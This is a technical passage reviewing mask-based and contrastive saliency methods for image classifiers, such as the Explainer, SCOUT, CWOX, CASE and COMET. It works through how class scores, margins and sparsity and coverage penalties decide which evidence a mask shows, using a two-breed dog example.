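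On ResNet-50, the masks from P-TAME raised the classifier's confidence for half of the test images. When Ntrougkas and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, the masks changed sharply, which is evidence that they depend on the classifier. Using predictions solves the problem of misclassified images, but only for the class that comes first, so a close runner-up still counts as absent.

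### Why a rival's mask can be empty

In the two-breed example, the body of a breed A dog adds 4 points to the logits of both breeds. If the photograph is in the Explainer's training set with the label A, the mask for A becomes the target mask, and the masks for B and C merge into the non-target mask. The classifier never receives the image under the mask for B, so that mask affects only the penalties on area and roughness, which are both lowest when it is empty. Covering the body, which takes up 30% of the image, increases the area penalty by the same amount whether the body adds 4 points to B's logit or none.

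The mask for A follows different rules, because the classification loss does depend on it. That loss uses sigmoids, so the constant in each logit matters, unlike with softmax. The table gives the classification loss for two constants, leaving out all the other terms:

| Visible regions | Constant 0 for every class | Constant −5 for every class |
|---|---|---|
| Facial mark | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| Body and facial mark | 1.57 | 0.21 |

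With a constant of 0, the full photograph gives B a probability of 0.98. The classifier is wrong about B, and hiding the body lowers the loss by lowering B's score. With a constant of −5, the full photograph gives A a probability of 0.73 and B 0.27. The classifier is now right about both breeds, but it needs the body to recognise A, so the loss is lower when the body stays visible.

The second case is closer to the accurate classifier that Stalder and colleagues assume. In this case, the Explainer's best output is a mask for A that includes the body and an empty mask for B. Anyone comparing the two masks would conclude that the body is evidence for A alone, although it raises both logits equally.

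A mask optimised for this image alone, such as an extremal perturbation for class B, would instead select the body, as the smallest area that restores B's logit. If a trained network leaves the rival's mask empty but an optimised mask for the same rival isn't empty, the classifier does have evidence for the rival, and the trained network has learned to leave it out.

P-TAME has a milder form of the same weakness. At each step, its training program penalises the masks of 64 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, including the predicted one. When the photograph shows breed A, the mask for a rival breed B is among them only about 6% of the time. But each class has about 1,280 training images, so one pass through the data still penalises B's mask about 80 times on photographs of breed A.

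The Explainer receives no labels after training, so it can't always leave the right masks empty. Training rewards it for including the dog's body in breed B's mask when the photograph shows breed B. To also leave that mask empty when the photograph shows breed A, the Explainer has to distinguish the breeds itself. If it can't, some of the body may appear in both masks.

Stalder and colleagues show a photograph without a bottle for which VGG-16 gave "bottle" a probability of over 60% and the Explainer produced a clear "bottle" mask. They take this as a sign that the masks remain sensible when the classifier is wrong. They may be right, but both networks learned from the same photographs and labels, so the Explainer could have independently misidentified the same object as a bottle.

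They also found a few images in which the masks of several classes covered the same area, and described such cases as rare. We can infer little from this about how often classes share evidence, because the penalty on absent classes would make overlapping masks rare even if shared evidence were common.

### Classifiers trained together with their masks

A frozen classifier has normally not been trained on images with large parts blacked out or blurred. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that its scores on such images are therefore unreliable. Stalder and colleagues mention that their classifiers give fairly high scores to all classes when the image is all black.

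One solution is to train classifiers on masked images. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) compared mask networks trained against one fixed classifier with others trained against a pool of classifiers that kept learning. Training against the pool generally produced more contiguous masks, but a mask that has to work for a whole pool is less specific to any one classifier in it.

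Training a single classifier jointly with its mask network creates another problem, because the mask network can learn to encode the class in its choice of pixels, and the classifier can learn to read that code. Jethani and colleagues demonstrated this with L2X, an earlier method of this kind, on images of handwritten digits. The mask network selected a single pixel from each image, and the classifier still identified the digit correctly 96% of the time. One pixel can't show the shape of a digit. The mask network had recognised the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position.

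A fixed fill makes such codes easy to read, because the classifier can detect which values are missing. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) instead replaces each removed value with a random one from that feature's range in the data. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps found no leakage in their tests, which mostly used tabular data. But the method draws each replacement independently, which produces visible noise in a photograph, so the outline of the mask could still carry information.

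Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, use noise as the fill in a jointly trained image classifier. A mask network produces one mask per image, and random noise with the image's own average and spread replaces the rest. A ResNet-18 then classifies both the masked and the full image. The training loss has five equally weighted terms:

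- the classification error on the masked image
- the classification error on the full image
- a sparsity term that pushes the mask values towards a chosen distribution, with most values near 0 or 1
- a smoothness term
- a consistency term that keeps the classifier's internal vectors for the two images close together

On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 70.22% accuracy. The jointly trained network reached 69.76% on full images and 68.02% on masked ones. On CIFAR-100, which has smaller images, masking reduced accuracy more, to 67.04% from the ordinary network's 75.47%. The masks helped when Formby and colleagues moved ImageNet objects onto new backgrounds, where accuracy was 59.97% on masked images, compared with 57.23% for the ordinary network.

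Formby and colleagues describe the masks as causal explanations because the classifier makes its masked prediction from the masked image alone. The visible evidence is sufficient for that prediction, provided that the mask's outline doesn't also signal the class. The consistency term and the training on full images make such a signal harder to learn, but they don't rule it out. The prediction for the full image can draw on anything in the photograph, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

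These masks also can't separate entangled classes, because the network creates a single mask for all classes before classification. For a dog of breed A, the mask could show both the body and the facial mark without indicating which distinguishes A from B. Formby and colleagues suggest that this is why their masks often include regions that class-specific heat maps leave out.

*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) places the masks inside the classifier. A standard network computes feature maps at several resolutions. At each chosen stage, a small extra network assigns a 0 or a 1 to every position and removes the features marked 0. The model then adds the remaining coarse features to the finer ones and classifies the result. Training requires only image labels. An optional penalty gradually reduces the share of positions kept from 100% to 35% or 25%.

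AIM applies its masks to feature maps rather than to the input image. Each position in a feature map summarises a larger patch of the image, so a position on a bird can also carry information about the water behind it. Like the noise masks, AIM's masks aren't specific to a class.

Alshami and colleagues tested AIM on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines land birds and water birds with land and water backgrounds. In its strictest version, every training image has the matching background, so a classifier can label the training images correctly using only the background. On the worst-performing combination of bird and background, the ordinary ConvNeXt-tiny network reached 39.6% accuracy, and versions with AIM reached between 73.6% and 78.1%.

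They also measured how much of a heat map of the classifier's evidence fell on the bird. This share was 57.2% for the ordinary network and between 57.2% and 68.5% with AIM. One version raised the accuracy to 77.1% without changing the share, so higher accuracy does not prove more attention to the bird. On TravelingBirds, another dataset with misleading backgrounds, all four versions with AIM were more accurate than the ordinary network, but the share on the bird fell from 74.4% to 72.6% in one of them. The best version raised accuracy from 59.5% to 77.4% and the share to 85.0%.

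Such large gains in accuracy mean that the network with AIM responds to these images differently from the ordinary one. The AIM network's masks therefore can't explain the ordinary network's mistakes. To find out why the ordinary ConvNeXt-tiny mistook a land bird over water for a water bird, a researcher would have to keep that network frozen and compute masks for it.

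## Separating a class from the classes it resembles

Computing a separate map for each class doesn't guarantee that the maps will differ. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, show a photograph of a screwdriver for which GoogLeNet gave "screwdriver" a probability of 0.49 and "syringe" 0.38. They computed a heat map for each class with Grad-CAM, a common method that weights the network's feature maps by the gradient of the class score. The two maps were almost identical. When they contrasted the classes instead, the handle stood out for "screwdriver" and the shaft for "syringe".

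The most direct way to get this kind of contrastive explanation from a learned mask is to change the class score being optimised.

### Logits, probabilities and margins

In the preservation game, the optimiser looks for the mask that maximises

class score(masked image) − λ × area

where the area is the visible share of the image and λ is the size weight. A region stays in the mask as long as it adds more to the score than λ times its area. In the two-breed example, the body adds 4 points to breed A's logit and covers 30% of the image, so it stays while λ is below 4 / 0.30 = 13.3. The facial mark adds 2 points in 5% of the image and stays while λ is below 40.

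The result changes if the class score is the logarithm of A's probability. Showing the facial mark alone raises the probability from 1/3 to 0.787 and its logarithm by 0.86, so the mask includes the mark until λ reaches 17.2. Adding the body then raises the probability only to 0.879 and its logarithm by 0.11, so the mask excludes the body once λ exceeds 0.37.

The body adds 4 points to both the A and B logits, so it doesn't change the margin of A over B. Any positive λ therefore removes the body.

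| Class score | Body stays while λ is below | Facial mark stays while λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 13.3 | 40 |
| Log-probability of A | 0.37 | 17.2 |
| Margin of A over B | Never enters | 40 |

The log-probability lies between the other two scores because softmax cancels only what all classes have in common. The body still helps rule out the unrelated class C, even though it doesn't help tell A from B.

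Any of the gradient methods for single images could optimise a margin, since its gradient is the gradient of A's logit minus the gradient of B's. As with other class scores, maximising the margin favours masks that hide evidence for the rival, and matching its original value instead would discourage this. The margin also does not reflect how high the two logits are. Logits of 6 and 4 have the same margin as −3 and −5, so a mask can preserve the margin without making A the leading class.

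Most of the contrastive methods described next compute a heat map, and none of them optimises a mask by gradient. Thresholding can turn the heat map into a mask, or an optimiser can use it as a starting point.

### Multiplying and subtracting class maps

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, multiply three heat maps, position by position:

discriminant map = map(A) × complement of map(B) × map(confidence)

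Wang and Vasconcelos compute each map by multiplying the activations at each position of a network layer by the gradient of the relevant output and summing the results at that position. The complement of B's map is the map's largest value minus its value at each position, so it is high where B has little support. The confidence map uses the gradient of a measure of how sure the classifier is, such as its highest softmax probability. They include it because the maps of two similar classes both tend to cover most of the object and are too coarse to separate small details. Thresholding the product gives a binary mask.

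In the two-breed example, the body is the region that most supports B, so its complement is zero. The body therefore disappears from the product, however strongly it supports A, and the facial mark remains.

Wang and Vasconcelos tested SCOUT on CUB200, which contains photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 15 body parts and for attributes such as colour. They treated the parts whose attributes differ most between two species as the correct answer. For a VGG-16 network, SCOUT reached a precision of 0.84 when the rival species was chosen at random, compared with 0.76 for an earlier method by Goyal and colleagues that searches exhaustively for matching regions. When the rival was a smaller network's prediction, and so usually a more similar species, precision fell to 0.64 for SCOUT and 0.56 for the earlier method. SCOUT was also over a thousand times faster. But the correct answers come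 from human annotations, which record how the species differ, not which differences the classifier uses.

The same maps can also show shared evidence. Wang and Vasconcelos (2023), in *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions*, define an ambiguity map for two classes:

ambiguity map = map(A) × map(B) × map(1 − confidence)

The product is high in regions that support both classes and make the classifier less certain. In a photograph of a Pelagic cormorant, one such region was the head, which also resembles the head of a Brandt cormorant or a common raven. For a dog of breed A, a map of this product should pick out the body, which the discriminant map removes.

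Xie and colleagues subtract maps in two stages instead of multiplying them. Their method, CWOX, first finds which classes the classifier tends to confuse. They run the classifier on the training images, record the leading classes for each image, and group classes that often appear together in these lists into "confusion clusters". For ResNet50, one cluster contained "hare" and "wood rabbit", which look alike, and another contained "mouse" and "computer keyboard", which look nothing alike but often appear in the same photograph.

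For a new image, CWOX takes up to five leading classes, sorts them into their clusters and computes two kinds of contrast:

cluster contrast = map(cluster) − map(all other clusters)

class contrast = map(class) − map(other classes in the same cluster)

It sets negative values to zero in both cases and computes the class contrast only where the cluster contrast is positive. It computes a cluster's map by treating the cluster as a single class whose logit is log(sum of exp(logit(k)) over the classes k in the cluster).

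One example photograph shows two instruments, and the top five classes were "cello", "violin" and three kinds of plucked instrument. The first stage assigned the right side to the cello and violin cluster and the left side to the plucked instruments. Within the right side, the second stage highlighted the bottom of the body for "cello" and the middle of the strings for "violin". In the two-breed example, A and B would form a cluster. The first stage would show the body and the facial mark, because both help to separate the breeds from C, and the second would leave only the mark. CWOX thus keeps the evidence that similar classes share, but assigns it to their cluster.

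Xie and colleagues tested the maps on 10,000 ImageNet photographs by deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring how much the product P(class) × (1 − P(rivals)) fell. The product falls when the class becomes less probable or its rivals become more probable. After a deduction for large regions, the average drop for ResNet50 with Grad-CAM maps was 0.082 for the two-stage method and 0.068 for ordinary class maps. Contrasting each class with all the others in one stage gave 0.070 with subtraction and 0.052 with multiplication, the form they attribute to SCOUT. These differences are hard to interpret because the product also falls when deletion removes the evidence for every class.

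Their user study tested this more directly by asking participants to match two heat maps to two easily confused labels. Among 60 students on a machine-learning course, accuracy was 83% with the two-stage maps, 57% with the multiplied maps and 45% with ordinary ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary maps did not help these students tell the classes apart. Sixty first-year students without such training scored 75%, 51% and 40%.

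### Removing the shared gradient direction

The method of Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, works on the gradients behind a heat map. For each class, it calculates how the class score would respond to a small change in every activation of a late convolutional layer. Together these numbers form a vector. CASE also looks up the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target class on a validation set, and averages their gradient vectors. It then removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as this average:

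remaining gradient = g(A) − [g(A) · g(rivals) / |g(rivals)|²] × g(rivals)

The dot denotes the dot product, and the fraction measures how much of the rivals' direction the target's gradient contains. Weighting the activations by the remaining gradient gives the heat map.

If the body and the facial mark in the two-breed example are two internal features, each with an activation of 1, the gradient is (4, 2) for A and (4, 0) for B. The dot product of the two gradients and the squared length of B's gradient are both 16, so CASE subtracts B's gradient once. This leaves (0, 2), which excludes the body, as the margin does.

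The agreement depends on these particular numbers. If the body added 8 points to A and 4 to B, the margin would include 4 points from the body as distinguishing evidence. CASE would subtract B's gradient twice and again remove the body completely, because a projection depends only on the direction of the rival's gradient, not its strength. Suppose instead that the body adds 4 points to each breed, but B also has a facial mark of its own, worth 2 points and absent from this photograph. B's gradient then points in a slightly different direction, and CASE leaves 0.8 of the body's 4 points in A's map, while the margin leaves none.

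Williamson and colleagues measured how much the saliency maps of the two leading classes overlapped, using the top 5% of pixels in each map. They tested six methods on four convolutional networks. CASE was the only method whose median overlap was significantly below 50% on all four. Grad-CAM achieved this only on DenseNet-201, and no longer did when they took the activations from a different layer. Fewer than 20 channels were active for an average class in the original layer, compared with around 1,050 in the other. The measured overlap between two classes can therefore depend on which layer a method uses.

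CASE should produce low overlap because it removes the shared part by design, so low overlap doesn't prove that the remaining regions matter to the classifier. To test whether they do, Williamson and colleagues hid the top 5% of pixels and measured the loss of confidence in the predicted class. On ResNet-50, the loss was 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, which isn't a significant difference. CASE's more specific map therefore identified regions about as influential as Grad-CAM's.

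If two classes have nearly parallel gradients, the subtraction leaves almost nothing, and the map may show little more than noise. Williamson and colleagues found no such case in 4,774 maps. But even by their loosest criterion, they counted a remainder as negligible only if it was shorter than one ten-thousandth of the original gradient, so they would not have counted a remainder 1% as long as the original.

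### Exchanging regions with an image of the rival class

A different approach compares the photograph with a version of itself that shows the rival class. Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, train a cycle-GAN, a pair of networks that translate images of one class into another and back. It turns a photograph of class A into a counterfactual image of class B while ideally leaving everything else, such as pose and lighting, unchanged. They keep the pair only if the classifier gives B a high probability for the counterfactual, normally at least 0.8. They then copy part of the photograph into the counterfactual:

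hybrid image = m × photograph + (1 − m) × counterfactual

This is the formula for a masked image, with the counterfactual as the fill. The aim is to find the smallest mask that restores the original class, which Eckstein and colleagues write as minimising

area of m − [P(A) for the hybrid − P(A) for the counterfactual]

Some methods compute a heat map showing which differences between two images matter to the classifier, instead of adjusting the mask values by gradient. One way to compute the map is to add up gradients along a straight path from one image to the other. The methods then threshold the map at different levels, smooth the resulting regions and keep the best one.

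The mask leaves out shared evidence because the counterfactual already contains it. In the two-breed example, suppose the counterfactual shows the same body with a facial mark of breed B worth 2 points. Its logits are 4 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, so A has a probability of 0.119. Copying the body from the photograph does not change these values. Copying the face raises A's probability to 0.879, and the objective is 0.05 − 0.76 = −0.71. Copying the body as well worsens the objective to −0.41.

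Eckstein and colleagues compared heat maps that use the counterfactual with conventional ones on four datasets. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when smaller regions cause larger changes in the classification. One dataset contains electron microscope images of fly synapses that release different neurotransmitters, and a network can distinguish these types even though human experts can't. The best counterfactual map scored 0.79 on these images, and the best conventional map scored 0.61. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the scores were 0.84 and 0.79, respectively.

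The plain pixel-by-pixel difference between photograph and counterfactual also scored 0.84 on MNIST, but only 0.63 on the synapses. The gradients therefore add almost nothing to the image translation for simple digits. They are more useful for synapses, where the translation also changes pixels that matter little to the classifier and the gradients help to filter those out.

Every pair of classes needs its own cycle-GAN, so covering the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would require training 499,500 of them. The translation also works only between classes that look fairly similar, which is less of a problem here because those are the pairs that are hard to separate. A more serious limitation is that the cycle-GAN may reproduce only some of the ways a class can look, so the mask may miss distinguishing features that the counterfactual never changes.

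### The choice of rivals

Evidence that distinguishes a class from one rival may be useless against another. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, showed this with a small network for MNIST digits. They searched for sets of pixels whose joint pattern was most closely related to the network's output, and discarded sets that only repeated information from simpler ones. When they used only images of 7s and 1s, the important pixels included the top bar of the 7. When they used only 0s and 8s, the important pixels were in the bar in the middle of the 8. When they used all ten digits, the important pixels traced the general outline of each digit, and the bar of the 7 was no longer useful because other digits have a similar stroke.

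Reing and colleagues also averaged the results of two standard heat-map methods, and these averages stayed roughly the same in both settings. They present the comparisons as pictures without a numerical measure, and the pixel sets describe many images at once rather than explaining one. But the result follows from the shapes of the digits, and there is no reason to expect masks for single images to give a different result.

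When a class has more than one rival, the result also depends on how the method combines them. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) takes the logit of the chosen class and subtracts a summary of all the other logits, such as their mean or maximum. The table shows how long the body would stay in the mask for breed A with different summaries. The middle column uses the original three classes. In the last column, 998 unrelated classes replace C, each with a logit of 0 whatever is visible.

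| Rivals | Body stays while λ is below (3 classes) | Body stays while λ is below (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | Never enters | Never enters |
| One unrelated class alone | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Highest other logit | Never enters | Never enters |
| Mean of the other logits | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| All classes, through the log-probability | 0.37 | 12.1 |

When A is compared with an unrelated class, the body counts as much as it does for A's logit alone, because nothing cancels its contribution. Comparing A with the mean of the other classes gives almost the same result when there are 1,000 classes. Breed B's 4 points lower A's score by only 0.004, because B is one of 999 rivals. A mean over all the other classes doesn't produce a useful contrast when only a few of them resemble the target.

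The log-probability changes even more. With 1,000 classes, the facial mark alone gives A a probability of 0.7%, because the 998 unrelated classes remain possible. Adding the body raises it to 28%. For a classifier with many classes, a mask for the log-probability may therefore include nearly as much shared evidence as a mask for the logit, although the three-class example suggested that it would usually leave this evidence out.

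The methods choose rivals differently. SCOUT lets the user name the rival. CASE uses the same rivals for every image of a class, based on the network's past mistakes, while CWOX selects them from the leading classes for each image. Williamson and colleagues tried CASE with 1, 5 and 10 rivals, and the number made little difference to the overlap between maps or to the loss of confidence. This doesn't contradict the results for digits, because the experiment didn't include rivals that look completely different from the target. All the rivals were classes that the network often confuses with it, and these probably share much the same features.

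### Shared, one-sided and opposed effects

A margin combines two effects in one number. A region that adds nothing to either logit has a margin of 0, and so does the dog's body, which adds 4 points to both. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, keep the two effects separate:

effect on the margin = effect on A's logit − effect on B's logit

A feature's effect is shared if it raises both logits, one-sided if it mainly changes one of them, and opposed if it raises one and lowers the other. The body of the breed A dog has a shared effect. It adds 4 points to both logits, so it changes the difference between A and B by 4 − 4 = 0. The facial mark has a one-sided effect because it adds 2 points to A and none to B, which changes the difference by 2 − 0 = 2. A third feature that added 2 points to A and took 1 point from B would have an opposed effect and change the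 difference by 2 − (−1) = 3.

Visser and colleagues apply this to concepts, which are recurring patterns in a network's internal activations. They extract ten concepts for each class from a ResNet50 by describing its activations as sums of a few non-negative patterns. To find a concept's effect, they add up the gradients of the margin while increasing the concepts from zero to their strength in the image.

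The network often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. For this pair, several of the most important concepts strongly raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled out. One beagle concept favoured the foxhound, although an ordinary ranking for the beagle class might present it as evidence for a beagle. The network confuses beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often, and for that pair more of the same ten concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

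To check the rankings, Visser and colleagues removed the two highest-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This moved the margin further in the expected direction than removing random concepts did. The advantage over ordinary class rankings was clearest for concepts that favoured the rival class. Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact size of the scores because the ten concepts only approximate the activations.

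Another of their experiments suggests that the same concepts may carry both shared and distinguishing evidence. They changed the top two contrastive concepts and compared the effect on the margin between the two classes with the effect on a broader contrast, such as dogs against everything else. For beagles and foxhounds, the change also affected the broader contrast considerably, so the concepts that best separated the two breeds also carried general evidence for a dog. Pixels can have the same problem, since a muzzle may show both that an animal is a dog and which breed it is.

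The method scores concepts and doesn't locate pixels, but the same calculation works for a region of a mask. The classifier can be run with and without the region to measure the change in both logits. If the region has little effect on the margin, these changes would show whether its pixels are irrelevant or provide strong evidence for both classes.

### What a contrastive mask leaves out

A common objection to contrastive masks is that they hide most of what the classifier uses. In the two-breed example, the mask for the margin of A over B shows only 5% of the photograph, and that 5% accounts for 2 of the 6 points in A's logit. Someone who saw only this mask might conclude that the classifier does not use the dog's body.

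Williamson and colleagues found that hiding the top 5% of pixels in the CASE map lowered VGG-19's confidence by 0.132 on average. Score-CAM and LayerCAM, which do not contrast classes, lowered it by 0.147 and 0.154, and both differences from CASE were statistically significant. They explain that removing regions that several classes share can reduce confidence more than removing the regions that separate them. They say CASE is meant to show what separates one plausible class from another, and that other methods may be better at finding the pixels that most affect confidence.

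This reply is convincing for a comparison between two classes, because the body can't explain why A scored higher than B if it added the same amount to both. Leaving it out can also help people. Wang and Vasconcelos taught participants to distinguish two species of warbler that none of them could identify beforehand. After ten pairs of training images with SCOUT's regions highlighted and the rest darkened, the participants classified 95% of new images correctly. Accuracy was 77% after training with the whole image visible and 60% after training with random regions highlighted. SCOUT's regions therefore contain useful differences between the birds, but people could learn from these differences even if the classifier relied on others.

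The reply doesn't help if someone treats a contrastive mask as sufficient evidence for the class. In the 1,000-class version of the example, the facial mark preserves the full margin of A over B but gives A a probability of only 0.7%. A coverage penalty on A's logit, which discourages leaving evidence outside the mask, would restore the body to the mask, but the mask would then no longer isolate the difference between the breeds.

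Computing two masks avoids this conflict. A mask for A's logit would contain the body and the facial mark, and a mask for the margin would contain only the facial mark. Regions that appear only in the first mask are candidates for shared evidence. An image can have several good masks, so each candidate's effect on both logits still needs checking.

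## Sparsity and coverage penalties

The class score determines how much each region of a photograph contributes, but it does not limit how much of the photograph a mask may show. The easiest way to preserve the score is therefore to show all of it. Formby and colleagues trained a version of their classifier without the sparsity term, and its accuracy was 74.92% on both masked and full images, so the masks had probably stopped hiding anything important.

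A sparsity penalty limits the mask's area, but it can remove too much when a small part of the evidence is enough. The rest adds little to the score, so the optimiser leaves it out of the mask. A coverage penalty counteracts this by penalising class evidence left outside the mask. When two breeds have similar bodies, the balance between the two penalties largely determines whether the mask shows the body.

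### Limits on size

The L1 penalty is the sum of the mask values. A hundred pixels at 0.1 get the same penalty as ten pixels at 1, although the classifier receives a hundred faint pixels in the first case and ten clear ones in the second. An L0 limit restricts the number of pixels with nonzero mask values, however faint they are. Gradient descent can't handle this limit directly, because changing a value from 0.5 to 0.4 doesn't change the count.

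*SSplain* (Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025) enforces an L0 limit with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the problem into easier steps. The classifier grades retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature infants, from images of the blood vessels in the retina. The program keeps a mask and two adjusted copies of it. In each round, a gradient step improves the classification and smoothness of the mask while pulling it towards the copies. The program then updates one copy by keeping only the largest values, up to the permitted number, and setting the rest to 0, and the other by clipping all values to the range from 0 to 1. Correction terms build up wherever the mask and its copies still differ. After 50 rounds the program returns the mask rather than either copy, so the mask meets the limit exactly only if all three have converged.

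Sunger and colleagues prefer the L0 limit because the L1 norm only approximates it. In their experiments, however, the L0 version did only slightly better than an L1 version, and they saw no significant difference between the example maps. The two versions may have performed similarly because the program reset the L1 limit each round to the sum of the largest values that the L0 limit would have kept.

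Fixing the mask's area, as in extremal perturbations, makes the mask binary and removes the need to choose how heavily to penalize each pixel. SEAMS, by Trędowicz and colleagues, learns a budget instead, which lets the area vary between images, but the user still has to choose the weight on the budget.

The Explainer combines a price with a permitted range. For each class in the photograph's labels, Stalder and colleagues sort the mask values from largest to smallest and compare them with two templates. The lower template starts with enough ones to fill the minimum area, and the upper template with enough to fill the maximum area. All their other entries are 0. With Z for the number of pixels, the penalty is:

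bound penalty = (1/Z) × sum over i of [max(lower(i) − mask(i), 0) + max(mask(i) − upper(i), 0)]

Suppose a mask has ten pixels, a minimum area of 20% and a maximum of 50%. Its sorted values are 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, followed by four zeros. The second value is 0.4 below the lower template, and the sixth is 0.1 above the upper one, so the penalty is (0.4 + 0.1) / 10 = 0.05. The third, fourth and fifth values do not affect the penalty.

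The full area loss is:

area loss = average of target mask + average of non-target mask + average bound penalty over the labelled classes

A larger mask therefore still increases the penalty within the permitted range, because the penalty includes the average of the target mask. The minimum area can also affect which evidence appears. In the two-breed example, a minimum of 10% would require more than the facial mark, which covers 5%. The background adds nothing to the score, so the extra pixels would come from the body.

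| Limit | What the user sets | Can the area vary between images? | Intermediate mask values |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | A weight | Yes | Allowed |
| L0 limit | A maximum number of pixels | Yes, up to the maximum | Allowed |
| Fixed area | One or more areas | Only by choosing among several areas | Almost none |
| Learned budget | A weight on the budget | Yes | Usually few |
| Lower and upper bounds | Two areas and a weight | Yes, mainly within the range | Allowed between the bounds |

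All these limits use area to measure how much information the classifier can still use, which fails if the visible pixels are scattered. *From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025) tested a classifier on ImageNet-9, a collection of photographs from nine broad classes. The classifier reached 93.9% accuracy with evenly spaced pixels making up about 30% of each image, compared with 94.5% on full images, so hiding the other 70% removed very little information. A limit on area therefore forces a meaningful choice only if the pixels have to form regions, for example through a coarse grid or a smoothness penalty.

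The mask's area also has to be measured relative to the relevant part of the image. Formby and colleagues report that their masks were less useful for some medical images because the large black background was enough to satisfy the sparsity term. Sunger and colleagues avoid this by restricting the mask to the blood vessels and setting the area limit as a share of the vessel pixels.

### Penalties on evidence outside the mask

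A coverage penalty requires a second run of the classifier, on an image that shows only what the mask leaves out. The simplest version penalises a high score for the chosen class on this complement, as Dabkowski and Gal's loss does. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) first defines a mask by sufficiency and sparsity alone, then adds a complement term to find all the information relevant to a class.

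The Explainer uses the entropy of the classifier's output on the complement instead:

entropy term = (1/C) × sum over all C classes of p(k) × log p(k)

Here p(k) is the probability of class k when only the complement is visible. If the probabilities sum to 1, as with softmax, the term is lowest when all classes are equally probable, which is when the entropy is highest. With separate sigmoid outputs, each part of the sum would be lowest at a probability of about 0.37.

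High entropy requires the complement to contain no evidence for other classes, which a low score for the chosen class does not. Suppose the background of the two-breed photograph contained an object that added 3 points to class C. With the body and the facial mark inside the mask, the complement would give A a logit of 0, so a penalty on A's score would not favour enlarging the mask. But the classifier would give C a probability of 0.91, and the entropy would be only 0.37 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms), compared with a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. The entropy term would therefore favour adding the object to A's mask, although it is evidence for C.

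Stalder and colleagues also trained their network with Dabkowski and Gal's loss. On photographs of dogs, the dog masks from this loss gave "dog" an average probability of 61%, compared with 58% for those from the Explainer's own loss. Under the cat masks, the probability of "dog" was still 58% with Dabkowski and Gal's loss but only 6% with the Explainer's. Dabkowski and Gal's loss also produced larger and less precise masks. These differences can't be attributed to the entropy term alone, because the losses also differ in how they limit mask area and treat absent classes.

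Measuring coverage is harder when the classifier is still learning. Zhang, Lee and Wang (2024), in *Comprehensive Attribution*, train a mask network (the "selector") together with a predictor that classifies the masked image. If the selector first shows mostly background, the predictor learns to classify backgrounds, which rewards the selector for showing more background. On ImageNet-9, the classification loss was 0.0027 when both networks used the object and 0.0080 when both used the background, but about 0.03 when one used the object and the other the background. Training can get stuck on the background because changing only one network raises the loss.

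Their method, COMET, therefore adds a detector, a classifier that they train beforehand on full images and then keep fixed. The selector's loss is:

loss = L(predictor, masked image) − a × L(detector, complement) + b × max(area − t, 0)

L is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the correct class. The loss falls when the predictor recognises the class inside the mask and when the detector fails to recognise it outside. Areas up to the threshold t carry no penalty. The experiments used a = 5, b = 100 and t = 0.1.

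Zhang and colleagues define two properties of an ideal mask. A mask is sufficient if the visible part gives as much information about the label as the full image does, and complete if the hidden part gives none. Their example of an incomplete mask shows a dog's head and hides its body, and they assume that either part is enough to identify the class. For similar breeds, the body may only narrow the answer to a few candidates, but a complete mask still has to show it because that information helps predict the label.

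### Size and coverage in the two-breed example

The following calculation combines both penalties. The optimiser looks for the mask that maximises

log-probability of A − λ × area − μ × logit of A on the complement

where λ sets the price of area and μ the price of uncovered evidence. The mask keeps or removes each region whole, and the fill is neutral. Below are the values for each choice of regions, along with two other ways of measuring coverage. The background has no effect on the score, so any positive λ removes it.

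| Visible regions | Log-probability of A | Area | A's logit outside | Margin of A over B outside | Entropy outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.10 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0.38 |
| Facial mark | −0.24 | 0.05 | 4 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Body | −0.70 | 0.30 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Body and facial mark | −0.13 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |

With λ = 1 and μ = 0, the facial mark alone scores −0.24 − 0.05 = −0.29, and the mark with the body scores −0.13 − 0.35 = −0.48, so the optimal mask shows only the facial mark. A positive μ lowers the score of the facial mark alone to −0.29 − 4μ, because the body, which is outside the mask, still gives A a logit of 4. The score for both regions stays at −0.48, so adding the body is better once μ exceeds about 0.047. A larger area weight raises this threshold to 0.12 for λ = 2 and 0.72 for λ = 10.

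If the coverage penalty uses the margin of A over B, no value of μ will make the mask include the body. The body doesn't affect this margin, so adding it to the mask increases the area without reducing the coverage penalty.

The entropy version does bring the body into the mask. When only the body is outside, A and B each have a probability of 0.495 and C has 0.009. The entropy is then 0.74 nats, and moving the body into the mask raises it to the maximum of 1.10. At λ = 1, this increase outweighs the penalty for the extra area once the weight on the entropy exceeds 0.53, or 1.58 if the entropy is divided by the number of classes as in the Explainer's formula. But the body lowers the entropy only because it helps to rule out C. If the classifier had only the classes A and B, the body alone would make them equally probable, so the entropy would already be at its maximum and the body would stay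 outside the mask.

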